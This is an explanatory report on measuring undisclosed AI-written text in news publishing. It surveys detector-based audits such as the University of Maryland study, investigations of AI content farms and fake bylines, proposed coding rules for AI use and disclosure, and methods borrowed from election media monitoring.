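# Ongoing audits of undisclosed AI use in the news

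## How much AI-written text news outlets publish, and how this is known

News outlets now publish a good deal of text written by language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some outlets have a model turn weather data into a forecast story. Elsewhere, a reporter drafts an article and asks a model to rework half of it, or an outside columnist submits an essay that ChatGPT has polished. Most of these outlets do not tell their readers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) found signs of AI writing in about one in eleven articles that American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025.

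In Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*, Mohit Iyyer, the University of Maryland computer scientist who was the study's senior author, said that readers "generally don't have a way to know" whether a news or opinion piece came from a person or from AI. In a Pew Research Center survey that Russell and colleagues cite, 76% of Americans said it was important to be able to tell. Editors see more than readers do, but outsiders cannot inspect their records, and writers have fooled editors too. Outsiders therefore have to measure AI use from the published articles.

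Researchers call this kind of measurement an audit. They collect articles by a stated rule, apply the same test to each one and report the share that meets it. They don't need the newspapers' cooperation or consent. A one-off audit gives a figure for a particular period of weeks. An ongoing audit repeats the collection at intervals, in rounds called waves, and keeps the rule and the test the same so that later figures can be compared with earlier ones. Repeating the audit matters more here than in most fields because AI models and the way people use them change within months.

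An outlet is a single news title or site. Its owner is a company that may hold dozens of titles. Advance Publications, for example, owns pennlive.com, cleveland.com and al.com, and often runs the same article on more than one of them. Wire copy is text that an outlet takes from a news agency, such as the Associated Press, and publishes with little or no change. A guest contributor is someone, such as a senator or professor, who writes for an outlet that does not employ them. A content farm is a site that publishes large volumes of automated or copied articles for advertising income or influence.

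Nearly every percentage in this field comes from a detector, which is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Detectors wrongly flag some human writing and miss some AI writing, so the true share of AI-written articles, called the prevalence, may be somewhat higher or lower than the share an audit's detector flags.

### The University of Maryland audit

Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. About twice a week, their software checked each paper's news feed and downloaded up to 50 recent articles. The researchers ran every article through Pangram, a commercial detector. Several of the study's co-authors came from Pangram Labs, the company that makes it. Pangram scores each segment of a text and labels the whole as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. A mixed label means that some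 segments look human-written and others look AI-generated, but it does not show whether the writer used AI to tidy sentences or to write whole paragraphs.

Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles (17,059), labelling 5.2% AI-generated and 3.9% mixed. Only 1,453 of the 34,608 bylines in the collection had any AI text.

The audit's figures differ between versions, and some of those in circulation are out of date. The first preprint checked 100 flagged articles for disclosure and found that five told readers about the AI. The abstract of the conference version, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2026), still gives that count, but the fuller text reports seven disclosures in 200 articles. The figures for owners also changed. Maryland Today, working from the preprint, reported a rate of 20.9% for the newspaper chain Boone, while the later text puts Boone and a second chain, CherryRoad Media, at "over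 15%".

The average of 9.1% covers very wide differences, which the later text breaks down as follows.

| Comparison | Highest shares flagged | Lowest shares flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Print circulation | 9.3% of articles at papers below 100,000 | 1.7% at papers above 100,000 |
| Language | 31.0% of articles in languages other than English | 8.0% in English |
| Topic | Weather 27.7%, science and technology 16.1%, health 11.7% | Conflict and war 4.3%, crime and justice 5.2%, religion 5.3% |
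| Owner | Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, over 15% | Nash Holdings and Hearst, under 1% |
| State (English articles) | Maryland 16.5%, Alabama 13.9%, Tennessee 13.6% | New Hampshire 2.9%, Massachusetts 3.4% |

The most repeated finding is that smaller newspapers use more AI than large ones, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The comparison counts articles, so a few heavily automated papers can raise the figure for small papers. When Russell and colleagues counted each newspaper once, AI use averaged 8.5% at the 750 smaller papers and 5.0% at the 24 large ones, with medians of 2.9% and 1.8%. In a test that compares averages, chance alone would produce such a gap about three times in a hundred. A test that compares rankings, which gives little weight to a few extreme papers, found no detectable difference (p = 0.634). The researchers read this as modest evidence of a gap,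 with some small papers using AI heavily and many using little or none. It does not show that the typical small-town paper relies heavily on AI. The circulation figures are also mostly from 2019, cover only print copies, and exist for just over half of the articles.

Articles in languages other than English were flagged at a rate of 31%, but they made up just under 5% of the collection, so they account for only about 1.5 points of the 9.1% total. Most of the flagged ones were in Spanish. Some could be false alarms, if a bilingual paper ran its English stories through translation software and Pangram mistook the result for AI writing. Russell and colleagues tested this by translating 300 English articles into 12 languages with a language model. Translation lowered the AI scores on average, and it hid AI text from the detector far more often than it produced a false alarm, so it is unlikely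 to be the main cause of the high rate. However, the test used one translation model and no human translators, and the researchers call their cross-language results exploratory.

Weather has the highest share of AI-written stories of any topic, which fits the long use of templates for data-heavy stories. But weather stories were less than 1% of the collection, so even if all of them were AI-written, most of the 9.1% would have to come from other topics. The topic labels also contain some error. A small language model assigned them, and it agreed with human readers on 77% of a sample of 100.

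Ownership may be more informative than any of these, because it points to decisions that a company makes for all its papers. Pangram flagged 81% of Advance's weather stories, and Advance discloses that automation to readers. Boone's use was broad, with 67.7% of science and technology stories and 55.7% of lifestyle stories flagged. CherryRoad's use was concentrated in sport, at 37.8%. Nash Holdings, which owned the *Washington Post*, was near the bottom of the list. The researchers identified the owner for 87% of articles. They could not see company policies, so the pattern is consistent with central decisions but does not prove them.

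Wire copy also complicates the count. The team compared texts for similarity and found 16,580 articles that were copies or near-copies of others, with the Associated Press the most frequent source. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the exact duplicates AI-generated, against 14.3% of the near-copies. This may be because some papers have a model reword shared stories before running them, though the study did not test that explanation. If ten papers print one AI-written story, it should count as ten articles when measuring what readers see, but as closer to one when measuring how newsrooms work.

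The collection covers only newspapers whose websites had working feeds, so print-only papers are missing. The team also read samples by hand and found few disclosures of AI use. They found many more false claims in the articles Pangram labelled AI-generated than in those it labelled human.

### Opinion pages and ten reporters

Russell and colleagues also collected 44,803 opinion articles published between August 2022 and September 2025 in three prestigious papers, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. For June to September 2025, they could compare these with the same papers' news articles. Pangram flagged 4.56% of the opinion pieces and 0.71% of the news articles, a ratio of 6.4 to one. The ratio was about ten to one at the *Post* (5.51% against 0.55%), nearly seven to one at the *Journal*, and 1.6 to one at the *Times* (2.94% against 1.80%). About 86%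 of the flagged opinion pieces were mixed, so wholly machine-written columns were rare.

Guest contributors wrote most of the flagged opinion pieces. Of the 219 opinion writers with at least one flagged piece, most wrote for the papers only occasionally. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, while veteran columnists stayed below 0.5%. Editors don't see outside essays being drafted. The data also cover the period before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The flagged share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025.

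The third collection covers 20,132 articles from 14 newspapers by ten reporters, nine of them with at least a decade in the job. Pangram flagged almost nothing they wrote before ChatGPT, then 15.7% in 2023, 36.1% in 2024 and 40.4% in 2025. One reporter reached 90.1% in 2025 and another only about 2.3%. None told readers they had used AI. The researchers chose these ten because each already had at least three flagged articles in the main collection, so a steep rise was close to guaranteed. The series shows how fast a heavy user can take up the tools, but not how many reporters are heavy users. Since Pangram classified almost all of the same reporters' earlier work as human, their natural style is unlikely to have caused the later flags.

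In August 2026 the news site Semafor examined the same three opinion sections. Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, ran a month of guest columns, 310 in all, through Pangram. It labelled ten as AI, meaning that at least 80% of the text looked machine-written, and found AI text in another 40. Together these make up about one guest column in six. This share can't be compared directly with the 4.56% of a year earlier, because Albergotti counted only guest columns, while Russell and colleagues counted every opinion piece, including those by staff columnists, whom Pangram almost never flags. The share probably rose, but these two figures don't show by how much.

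Albergotti also asked writers how they had produced their columns, which the Maryland team could not do at scale. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller, whose *Journal* column Pangram had scored as 100% AI, said he now writes everything that way. Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, whose *Post* column had the same score, said the thinking was his own and that he had used ChatGPT to refine some arguments and check the grammar. Writers whose columns receive identical scores can evidently give quite different accounts of how they wrote them.

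Writers sometimes reject a detector's result. For *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, Harrison Dupré (2026) ran a November 2026 *Times* essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert through Pangram, which classified more than 70% of it as AI-generated. Several of his other 2026 pieces scored above 90%. Alpert denied using AI for any of them. A very low error rate supports claims about thousands of articles taken together, because the few mistakes hardly change the total, but it cannot establish what one person did. Russell and colleagues include a disclaimer to this effect on their first page.

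### Studies from other places, with other methods

Before the Maryland audit, Hanley and Durumeric's *Machine-made media* (2024) monitored machine-written articles on mainstream news and misinformation sites. It is now of historical interest because it predates the models writers currently use, and its mix of sites differs from the population of American newspapers.

*Echoes of automation* (Ansari et al., 2025) analyzed more than 40,000 news articles with several detectors, whereas the Maryland team relied mainly on one. According to the summary in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), it found a substantial rise in AI use, with local and college outlets adopting it most aggressively. Models wrote introductions more often than conclusions. The result for local and college outlets agrees with the Maryland finding on smaller outlets, and because it comes from a different set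 of tools, it is stronger evidence than a second run of the same detector would be.

*From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) reports a much lower figure for Turkey. Researchers trained their own classifier and applied it to random samples of 300 news items a year, from 2023 to January 2026, from three newspapers, one pro-government, one pro-opposition and one in between. It classified about 2.5% of items as rewritten or revised by AI. Turkish papers may use less AI than American ones, but 2.5% of 300 is seven or eight items, and a classifier with even a small false positive rate could flag that many in wholly human text. The yearly pattern adds to the doubt, because AI use apparently fell after 2023 and recovered in January 2026, while it was spreading nearly everywhere else. A change of a few items in either direction would produce that pattern.

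Another approach tracks word use across many articles instead of judging each one. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 continue human-written news texts, compared its wording with the human originals, and listed the words it overuses in each language. In a large archive of published news, those words became more common over time, while matched comparison words did not. This method can be used in languages where AI detectors are poor or untested. However, it cannot estimate the share of articles that contain AI-written text, and some of the rise may come from people who picked up the words by reading them so often.

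The newest figure for American news comes from *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), by a group that overlaps with the Maryland team. The paper tested how well general-purpose models such as Claude and Gemini recognise AI writing. To avoid text that any model had seen in training, the group took 1,000 news articles and opinion pieces from 10 and 11 November 2026. A newer version of Pangram labelled 188 of them AI and the rest human. That share, 18.8%, is about double the Maryland figure. But the sample was collected to test detectors and covers only two days, so its mix of outlets may not resemble that of the American press. The result is a reason to repeat the 2025 audit properly, but it doesn't replace a new audit.

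Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tracked AI-generated text across the web as a whole in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 successive snapshots in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran two detectors and corrected the results for the errors each tends to make, partly by checking what the detectors flagged before language models were in wide use, when nearly every flag had to be a mistake. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

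Those pages include ones from dog-walking services and roofing firms as well as newspapers, so 24% is not a figure for news. It also counts every page in a snapshot, including old ones, while the Maryland audit counted only new articles. In a familiar pattern, AI text was most common on the sites that few others link to (27.5%) and least common on the most heavily linked ones (11.6%). Because the team applied the same corrected method to every snapshot, they can tell that growth has sped up, which no single news audit can.

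### Investigations and lists of cases

Journalists have also investigated the subject by starting with one suspicious site and finding out who runs it. Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news site owned by the public broadcaster WHYY, spent months watching a group of websites once tied to local papers, including the Northeast Times, the South Philly Review and centraljersey.com. In *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?*, Binswanger and Comber-Wilen (2026) wrote that the sites seemed to have "gone rogue". They found at least three journalists whose author pages on centraljersey.com carried stories they had not written and photographs of other people. One of the three works for WHYY. Deck (2026) highlighted this finding for the journalism site Nieman Lab. It is stronger evidence than a detector's score because a named person can say whether a story is theirs.

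A Florida investigation found evidence that no text detector would have found. In WUWF's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven 'local news outlet'* (2026), the Florida Trib reported that three supposedly local sites ran on the same source code. An analyst said he was "99% confident" that one operator managed them all. At least nine of the sites' listed reporters shared names with people accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy.

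Such sites seem to be multiplying. Dan Kennedy, who writes the Media Nation blog on local journalism, noted a sudden increase around Boston in the autumn of 2026. He pointed to a count by Maggie Scales of the Lexington Observer, who found four AI news networks covering the town of Lexington, Massachusetts. New sites like these rarely appear in newspaper directories, so an audit that draws its list from one, as the Maryland team's did, will mostly miss them. The Maryland audit did happen to include one, the Argonaut, which turned out to be written entirely by AI under the names of reporters who appear not to exist.

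Established titles can change in much the same way. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) examines Quartz, a respected business title that a Canadian software company bought in 2025. On 8 October 2026, a single byline appeared on at least 52 articles on subjects from dog breeds to cybersecurity, and Waugh estimated their total length at around 20,000 words. Most were rewrites of other outlets' stories. The volume is the main evidence. It makes a persuasive case that some heavy automation was used, but doesn't show how much of any one article a person wrote or checked. Anyone can repeat Waugh's method by counting bylines.

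Waugh's article ran in Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, which also keeps a running list of cases where AI in journalism has gone wrong. The July 2026 edition of the list, *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), opens with a *New York Times* report that attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre words he had never said, taken from an AI summary of his views. The Mississippi Free Press published an AI column by a fake author and grew suspicious only when the invoice arrived under another name. *Wired* had caught a supposed freelancer, "Margaux Blanchard", in the same way a year earlier. The Australian site Crikey took down a series of articles because a real writer had used ChatGPT in editing them, against its rules.

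A list like this shows what kinds of cases occur and how they come to light, often through a paperwork accident. Its cases mostly rest on an outlet's own admission or correction, so they are stronger evidence than a detector's flag. It cannot give a rate, because it has no denominator and a case gets in only if somebody notices it and, usually, the outlet admits it. An outlet that checks its contributors carefully may appear more often than one that never checks. If the list grows next year, the cause could be more AI writing or more readers using detectors.

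Almost everything known about AI writing in the news therefore comes from single snapshots or collections of cases, and the exceptions are narrow. Russell and colleagues' opinion series covers three years but only three newspapers, and they assembled it all at once from an archive. The Turkish samples also come from three newspapers. Visokay and colleagues have a regular, error-corrected series, but it covers the web, of which news is a small part, and no such series exists for news itself. The Maryland team has promised to update its public dashboard with new articles and new disclosure checks, which would begin to turn its snapshot into an ongoing audit. Without such updates, 9.1% remains a figure for one summer, and any comparison with a later number has to allow for differences in the sample, the detector version, or both.

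## What counts as undisclosed AI use

An article contains undisclosed AI use when a language model wrote or substantially rewrote some of its text, and neither the article nor a notice tied to it discloses this. An audit has to measure AI use and disclosure separately, using different evidence for each. A detector may miss an AI-written story or flag a human-written one. Coders, the people who read and classify articles by written rules, may overlook a line at the foot of a page or accept as disclosure a policy page that few readers open, and these errors would make the audit's figure wrong even if the detector were excellent.

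Russell and colleagues count an article as using AI if Pangram labels its text AI-generated or mixed. Anyone with the same software can repeat the count, but the definition depends on Pangram's categories. Pangram returns more detailed labels than the three the team reported, and the team grouped "possibly AI" and "likely AI" under mixed, along with texts that combine human and machine passages. "Possibly" and "likely" appear to describe the software's confidence rather than the text's composition, so some articles reported as mixed may be ones that Pangram could not classify confidently. A new audit should report uncertain articles separately from mixed ones.

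### From spelling checks to full generation

Journalists use language models for anything from fixing commas to writing entire articles. The scale below orders these uses roughly from the smallest contribution to the largest.

| Use | What the model does | Counts as AI use? |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and style checks | Corrects or tightens sentences that a person wrote | No |
| Translation | Puts a person's article into another language | Yes, with its own code |
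| Summarising | Condenses a text into a summary that readers see | Yes, for the summary |
| Rewriting | Recasts whole passages of an existing text | Yes |
| Drafting | Writes a version from notes, which a person then edits | Yes, unless the editor replaces nearly all the wording |
| Full generation | Writes the whole article, with little or no editing | Yes |

The order is rough because a model can supply wording, content or both. An accurate translation changes all the wording but keeps the facts. A model that drafts from a reporter's notes supplies the sentences and may add claims that aren't in the notes. Detectors respond mainly to wording, so a score does not show where on the scale an article belongs, as the Dartmouth provost's column illustrated.

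The definition excludes uses that leave no AI-generated text in the article, such as transcribing an interview or summarizing a long document for the reporter to read, even when they cause harm. For example, an AI summary led to a *New York Times* report misquoting Pierre Poilievre, but no detector run on the article is designed to find that summary.

Almost nobody wants a notice for a spelling check. Russell and colleagues suggest that newspapers allow AI grammar and style edits without a notice, require one for summaries and deeper rewrites, and forbid full generation. France Médias Monde (2025), the French public group that runs France 24, lets its journalists use AI for spelling, transcription and summaries, and for translations to work from, as long as it does not replace editorial work. When the BBC designed its AI labels, audiences said that marking every grammar check would make the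 labels meaningless.

Several other newsrooms forbid using AI to generate news, though some allow exceptions. Under Radio France's *Annexe à la Charte d’engagements et d’usages de l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), staff may not use AI to generate text from scratch, except in content that teaches the public about AI and in internal experiments. That rule does not clearly cover a reporter who writes a poor draft and has a model rewrite it. The *Michigan Daily*, a student newspaper, bans generative AI for all content and may fire staff who use it. In guidance updated in May 2026, the BBC advises staff that generative AI should not directly create news, but it will consider exceptions after a pilot.

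The disagreement is over intermediate levels of AI use, where the rules depend on judgments of degree. The Conseil de presse du Québec, Quebec's press council, requires outlets to identify text that AI has "substantially" generated. BBC staff must disclose AI that had a "material or significant impact" on a piece, and they have to consider how much of it a journalist created and how much the AI did. For example, BBC guidance says that an AI transcript of a press conference used for research needs no disclosure, but a whole article that AI helped to translate does. In an interview published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025), the BBC also gave translation as its example, under the broader principle of labelling AI use wherever the audience might be "materially misled".

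The Swiss Press Council's *Guidelines* focus instead on responsibility, which journalists and editors ultimately bear for anything a machine has generated. That is a sound ethical principle, but it doesn't give an audit's coders a criterion for identifying undisclosed AI use.

The Reuters Institute's *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* reports that almost everyone wants a label on some AI content, but there is little agreement on what to label or how. In a 2025 survey from the same institute, which Russell and colleagues cite, 19% of people were comfortable reading AI-generated news and 30% were comfortable with a mixture of AI and human work. Since most people were not comfortable with either, a notice that covered only fully AI-generated news would leave out much of what bothers them.

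A reasonable line falls between style checks and rewriting. "Substantially" is too vague for coders to apply, so a workable rule is to count cases where a model composed, or reworded most of, a continuous passage of about 50 words or more. The threshold is based on the limits of detection software. Russell and colleagues tested quotations separately only when they were around that length, because Pangram becomes less reliable on shorter texts. The rule would miss a single invented sentence, which can do more harm than three bland paragraphs, so an audit that also aims to measure harm should check facts separately.

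### What a reader can see

Outlets disclose AI use in four main ways, and readers are far more likely to come across some of them than others.

A note on the article, such as a sentence under the headline or at the end, is the strongest form of disclosure because people reading that story can see it. Coders still have to check what the note covers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) has a three-point summary marked "AI generated" above the news story. The mark properly discloses AI use in the summary, but readers still don't know whether AI was used in the story. A coder who recorded only that a label was present would count the whole page as disclosed.

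A byline discloses AI use only if it names the AI, and most impersonal bylines don't. Among the copied articles in the Maryland collection, 701 were by "Staff Reports" and 404 by "Advance Local Weather Alerts". The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* recounts an investigation by the news site Futurism into a company that bought dozens of legitimate publications and published thousands of articles under more than 50 author personas. After Futurism asked about them, the company deleted dozens of fake profiles and admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people". It then kept publishing AI-generated stories under "editorial team" bylines or real people's names. An audit should treat these new bylines as no disclosure, because they still didn't disclose that the stories were AI-generated.

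A site-wide policy is a page explaining how an outlet's journalists may use AI. Readers have to look for it, and even then they won't know whether a model wrote the story they were reading. A machine-readable label is a tag in the page's code or in an attached file. Search engines and browser tools can use it, but readers see it only if some software displays it. The location matters because another site can copy a story without the policy page. Under the Québec council's rule, outlets should build the identification into the content, and make it inseparable where possible, so that nobody can share the text without it.

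The Maryland software stripped headers, footers, advertisements and leftover page code from each article before analysis. This suits a detector, which should score only the story, but it can also remove a notice disclosing AI use. Coders therefore need the full page as the reader saw it, preferably as a screenshot saved with the underlying code.

### The check of 200 flagged articles

Russell and colleagues took 200 articles that Pangram had flagged, each from a different newspaper, and looked for disclosures by hand. The author had disclosed nothing in 193 cases (96.5%), and the publisher had disclosed nothing in 188 (94.0%). Given the sample size, the true shares could plausibly lie between 93.0% and 98.3% for authors, and between 89.8% and 96.5% for publishers.

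They also sorted the 200 outlets by policy. Twelve publicly allow AI under conditions, among them Penn Live and the *Amsterdam News*. Two ban it, the *New York Post* and the *Michigan Daily*. The other 186 had no public policy that the researchers could find. (The paper's introduction says that only 12 newspapers have any policy, which overlooks the two bans.)

This section counts AI use as disclosed only if a notice is tied to the article, so only the seven author disclosures qualify, and 96.5% is the figure for undisclosed AI use. The 94.0% figure reflects how few newspapers have told the public anything about AI in general. The 12 publishers counted as disclosing match the 12 outlets whose policies allow AI, so "publisher disclosure" appears to mean a page somewhere on the site.

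Practice can also differ from policy. The sample policy the researchers reproduce requires journalists to disclose AI use to their audience. Only seven of the 200 articles carried a disclosure, so at least five of the 12 outlets that allow AI ran a flagged article without one. Both outlets that ban AI also ran a flagged article. In each case, an outside contributor may have written the article, a staff member may have broken the rule, or Pangram may have been wrong. The check can't distinguish these explanations, but it shows that an audit should never infer what is in an article from the policy of the paper that ran it.

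Because each newspaper supplied one article, the result describes newspapers better than it describes articles. A chain that automates and labels hundreds of stories counts no more than a weekly with one flagged column. Advance's weather reports are the most obvious possible source of distortion, but they can't change the result much. Only about 400 of the flagged articles were weather stories, so even if all of them had notices, the share of flagged articles with a disclosure would rise by only two or three points.

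### Hard cases

A human-written article can quote an AI-written statement. The *Calexico Chronicle*, a California newspaper, ran a story about a grant for school grounds. Pangram labelled the article human, but one quotation looked AI-generated, and the researchers thought the source had probably supplied it that way. Russell and colleagues tested longer quotations in 30,462 articles and found AI-written ones in 1,376. In 973 of those articles, the rest of the text was human-written.

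Articles that quote a source's AI-written words need their own code, because quotation marks attribute the words to the speaker and the newspaper itself has not used AI. Coders should also remove long quotations before running the detector, or a school official's use of ChatGPT may put a reporter's story in the mixed category. The exception is a made-up quotation. In a *Suncoast News* article that Pangram labelled AI-generated, most of the quotations did not appear in the transcript of the meeting it reported. Coders can check quotations against a recording or transcript if one exists, but otherwise they may not be able to tell whether a quotation is real.

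Small papers often run press releases almost word for word, so an audit will flag AI text in their pages even if nobody in the newsroom used AI. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports a Pangram Labs study of 178,672 English-language releases on PR Newswire, the largest American distributor. Pangram found AI text in 34% of the releases over 12 months, and in 48% of those from June 2026. HelloNation, which issues marketing articles for local businesses, put out 2,265 releases, of which 2,198 were fully AI-generated. Pangram benefits from findings like these, but even half that rate would affect an audit.

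An AI-written press release counts as AI use when an outlet prints it as its own article, without quotation marks, because the reader receives machine-written text. The company that issued it used the AI rather than the outlet, and a separate record of the text's source captures that difference. A credit line naming the company discloses the source of the text but not the use of AI.

**An advice column.** Pangram flagged replies in *Dear Annie*, a column that runs on many newspaper sites, and labelled a *Washington Post* column answering a letter about loneliness as mixed, meaning partly AI-generated. People may mind this more than an AI-written story about a shop opening, because they wrote to a person. That is a reason to report advice columns as a separate category, though the coding still depends on the text. Coders should score only the reply, since a reader who drafts a letter with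 ChatGPT is an outside source, like an official who supplies a quotation.

Advance discloses that it automates weather reports. If the notice appears on each report, the AI use is disclosed. If it appears only on a page about the company's use of AI, the reader of a storm warning probably never sees it, and the report counts as undisclosed. The BBC advises directly disclosing output that no person reviews, which supports the stricter reading. Coders also have to leave out reports made by older weather software, which slots temperatures into fixed sentences without using a language model.

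**A human article translated by machine** combines human reporting with a model's wording, and the BBC's advice calls for a notice. A detector will miss most of these articles. In the Maryland team's translation test, Pangram flagged only four of the 100 human-written articles when they were translated into Spanish, and 28 when they were translated into Japanese. Coders can identify a machine translation from a credit line or by finding the original, often on a sister site, though a person may have translated that original by hand.

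**An old story rewritten by AI.** Russell and colleagues found a reporter who appeared to have republished work from 2021 in AI-assisted form in 2025. They recovered the earlier texts from the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages. The facts and the byline are genuine, but a model has reworded the text, so this is rewriting and counts as undisclosed AI use. Coders can classify the new version without finding the original, but if they find it, they also learn that the news is four years old, which the reader wasn't told.

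**A guest column by an invented author.** OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a campaign run from Iran that the company named Bogus Bylines. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators made up seven authors, used ChatGPT to pitch and polish long articles for small outlets around the world, and placed almost 100 articles. Most were about the war between the United States and Iran. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors and later took down their author pages. OpenAI thought the campaign looked like the work of a commercial operator for hire, but could not identify the operator.

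This campaign deceived readers about both who wrote the columns and how. An audit should record these separately, because either can occur alone. A propagandist can write every word by hand under a false name, and a real senator can submit a column that ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI could see what the accounts asked ChatGPT to do, but an outside auditor sees only a column with a name attached, and can run a detector and search for traces of the author. Since "pitch and polish" leaves open how much of each article the model wrote, "part" is the cautious code for a column from this campaign. One of the personas also posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can publish without staff review. Such posts are weak evidence about an outlet's editing, so an audit should exclude them or count them separately.

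### The codes

Coders can handle all of these cases by recording each article's AI use, its disclosure and the origin of its text.

| Record | Code | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | None found | No passage of about 50 words or more appears to be a model's work |
| | Quotation only | Such a passage appears only in a quotation or a reader's letter |
| | Translation | A model translated a person's article |
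| | Part | A model wrote or recast at least one such passage |
| | Whole | A model wrote or recast all or nearly all of the text |
| | Cannot tell | The text is too short, the detector gives no firm result, or the evidence conflicts |
| Disclosure | On the article | A note or byline names AI and covers the passages in question |
| | Elsewhere only | Only a site-wide policy or a machine-readable label mentions AI |
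| | None | No mention of AI, or a mention that covers some other part of the page |
| | Cannot tell | The saved page is incomplete |
| Origin | Staff | The outlet's own journalists or systems produced the text |
| | Outside contributor | A real person whom the outlet doesn't employ wrote or submitted it |
| | Supplied copy | It came from a news agency, a syndicated column or a press release |
| | Untraceable author | Searches turn up no sign that the named author exists |
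| | Cannot tell | The page does not show where the text came from |

An article counts as undisclosed AI use if its AI code is "part" or "whole" and its disclosure code is "elsewhere only" or "none". Translations without a notice also meet the definition, but they belong on a separate line because detectors find so few of them that a combined total would depend on how hard the coders had searched for originals. The table below shows the codes for the hard cases, which are assumed to have no notice unless the table mentions one.

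| Case | AI use | Disclosure | Origin | Undisclosed AI use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human article quoting an AI-written statement | Quotation only | None | Staff | No |
| Reprinted AI-written press release | Part or whole | None | Supplied copy | Yes |
| Advice column with an AI-written reply | Part or whole | None | Staff or supplied copy | Yes |
| Automated weather report, notice on the story | Whole | On the article | Staff | No |
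| Automated weather report, notice on a policy page | Whole | Elsewhere only | Staff | Yes |
| Human article translated by machine | Translation | None | Staff | Yes, on its own line |
| Old story rewritten by AI | Part or whole | None | Staff | Yes |
| Column by an invented author | Part | None | Untraceable author | Yes |

The instructions should forbid coders from recording "none found" when they can't tell. Asking the writer often won't help. Russell and colleagues studied ten reporters who used AI heavily and emailed all those with a public address, but none replied. An audit can report the uncertainty as a range. If coders read 1,000 articles, find undisclosed AI use in 80 and can't tell in another 30, the share in that sample is between 8% and 11%, before any correction for the detector's mistakes.

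## What election observation and media monitoring offer

An audit team can use coding rules to classify articles, but it must also decide which outlets to read, for how long, and what it can claim about the outlets it doesn't read. Election observers and media researchers have worked on these problems for decades and, like audit teams, are outsiders with limited money.

### Media monitoring during election campaigns

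International organisations send missions to judge whether a country's election was fair. A mission's media analyst checks how television, radio and newspapers treat the candidates. The standard account of the method is *Guidelines on Media Analysis during Election Observation Missions* (2005). The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, prepared the guidelines with the European Commission and the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

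Analysts can't measure media pluralism directly, so they first break it into things they can record: each politician's name, the airtime or column space they get, and a score for how favourable the coverage is. An audit of AI use does the same when it splits "undisclosed AI use" into separate codes for the text and the notice.

Next, the analyst surveys the country's media, noting each outlet's ownership, reach and audience size, and whether it serves a linguistic or ethnic minority. Public broadcasters have priority because their public funding gives them a stronger duty to be fair. The analyst adds the main private broadcasters and all the most important national dailies. Small outlets are included for specific reasons, such as influence within a minority or a readership among political elites.

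These criteria favour influential outlets, which makes sense for studying what voters saw. They would work badly for an AI audit if copied unchanged, because the heaviest AI use in the University of Maryland data was at some small papers and in articles in languages other than English. An audit can still adopt the practice of deliberately adding small outlets and giving the reason for each one.

Once the analyst has chosen a set of outlets, the advice is "to stick to it and not to modify it" until observation ends, because otherwise the figures stop being comparable. Suppose an audit follows three newspapers with AI text in 2%, 4% and 12% of their articles, an average of 6%. If the team replaces the third paper with one at 3%, the average drops to 3%, though no newspaper has changed how much AI text it publishes.

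Missions try to monitor the whole campaign. If they lack the resources, the Venice Commission advises them to monitor fewer outlets rather than shorten the period. Monitoring ten outlets only in the last week of a two-month campaign would show that week's coverage, which may be unlike the rest. That would take 70 days of monitoring, about enough to cover only one outlet for the whole campaign. In a news audit, software makes collection easy, so this trade-off mainly affects the work that people do by hand, such as looking for disclosures. The Maryland team checked only 200 of its flagged articles for them.

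Monitors divide coverage into units of two sizes. A "unit of context" is a continuous stretch on one subject, which in a newspaper is nearly always an article. Each segment within it about one politician is a "recording unit", which monitors code separately. They measure broadcast segments in seconds and printed ones in square centimetres, because counting mentions would treat a passing reference and a long interview as equal. Before coding, monitors train for about a week, which includes tests of whether they code alike.

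The same problem arises with AI text. If a newspaper publishes ten articles of equal length, one wholly AI-written and another with AI text in a tenth of its length, AI use affects 20% of the articles but 11% of the text. An audit should report both figures if its detector can locate the AI passages reliably. The article is the natural unit for disclosure because a notice usually covers an article, but the passage is better for measuring how much of the text is AI-written.

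Monitors also keep the original newspapers and recordings with their data so that others can check the coding. This matters even more online, where an outlet can edit or delete an article without leaving a trace. They take notes on problems that numbers can't capture, such as inaccurate reporting or a major story that an outlet ignored.

The Venice Commission warns that although analysts call the chosen outlets a sample, the results are "purely descriptive" and support no conclusion about unmonitored outlets. Few readers of a monitoring report are likely to keep that in mind, because a table of percentages looks much like an opinion poll.

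### Parallel vote tabulation

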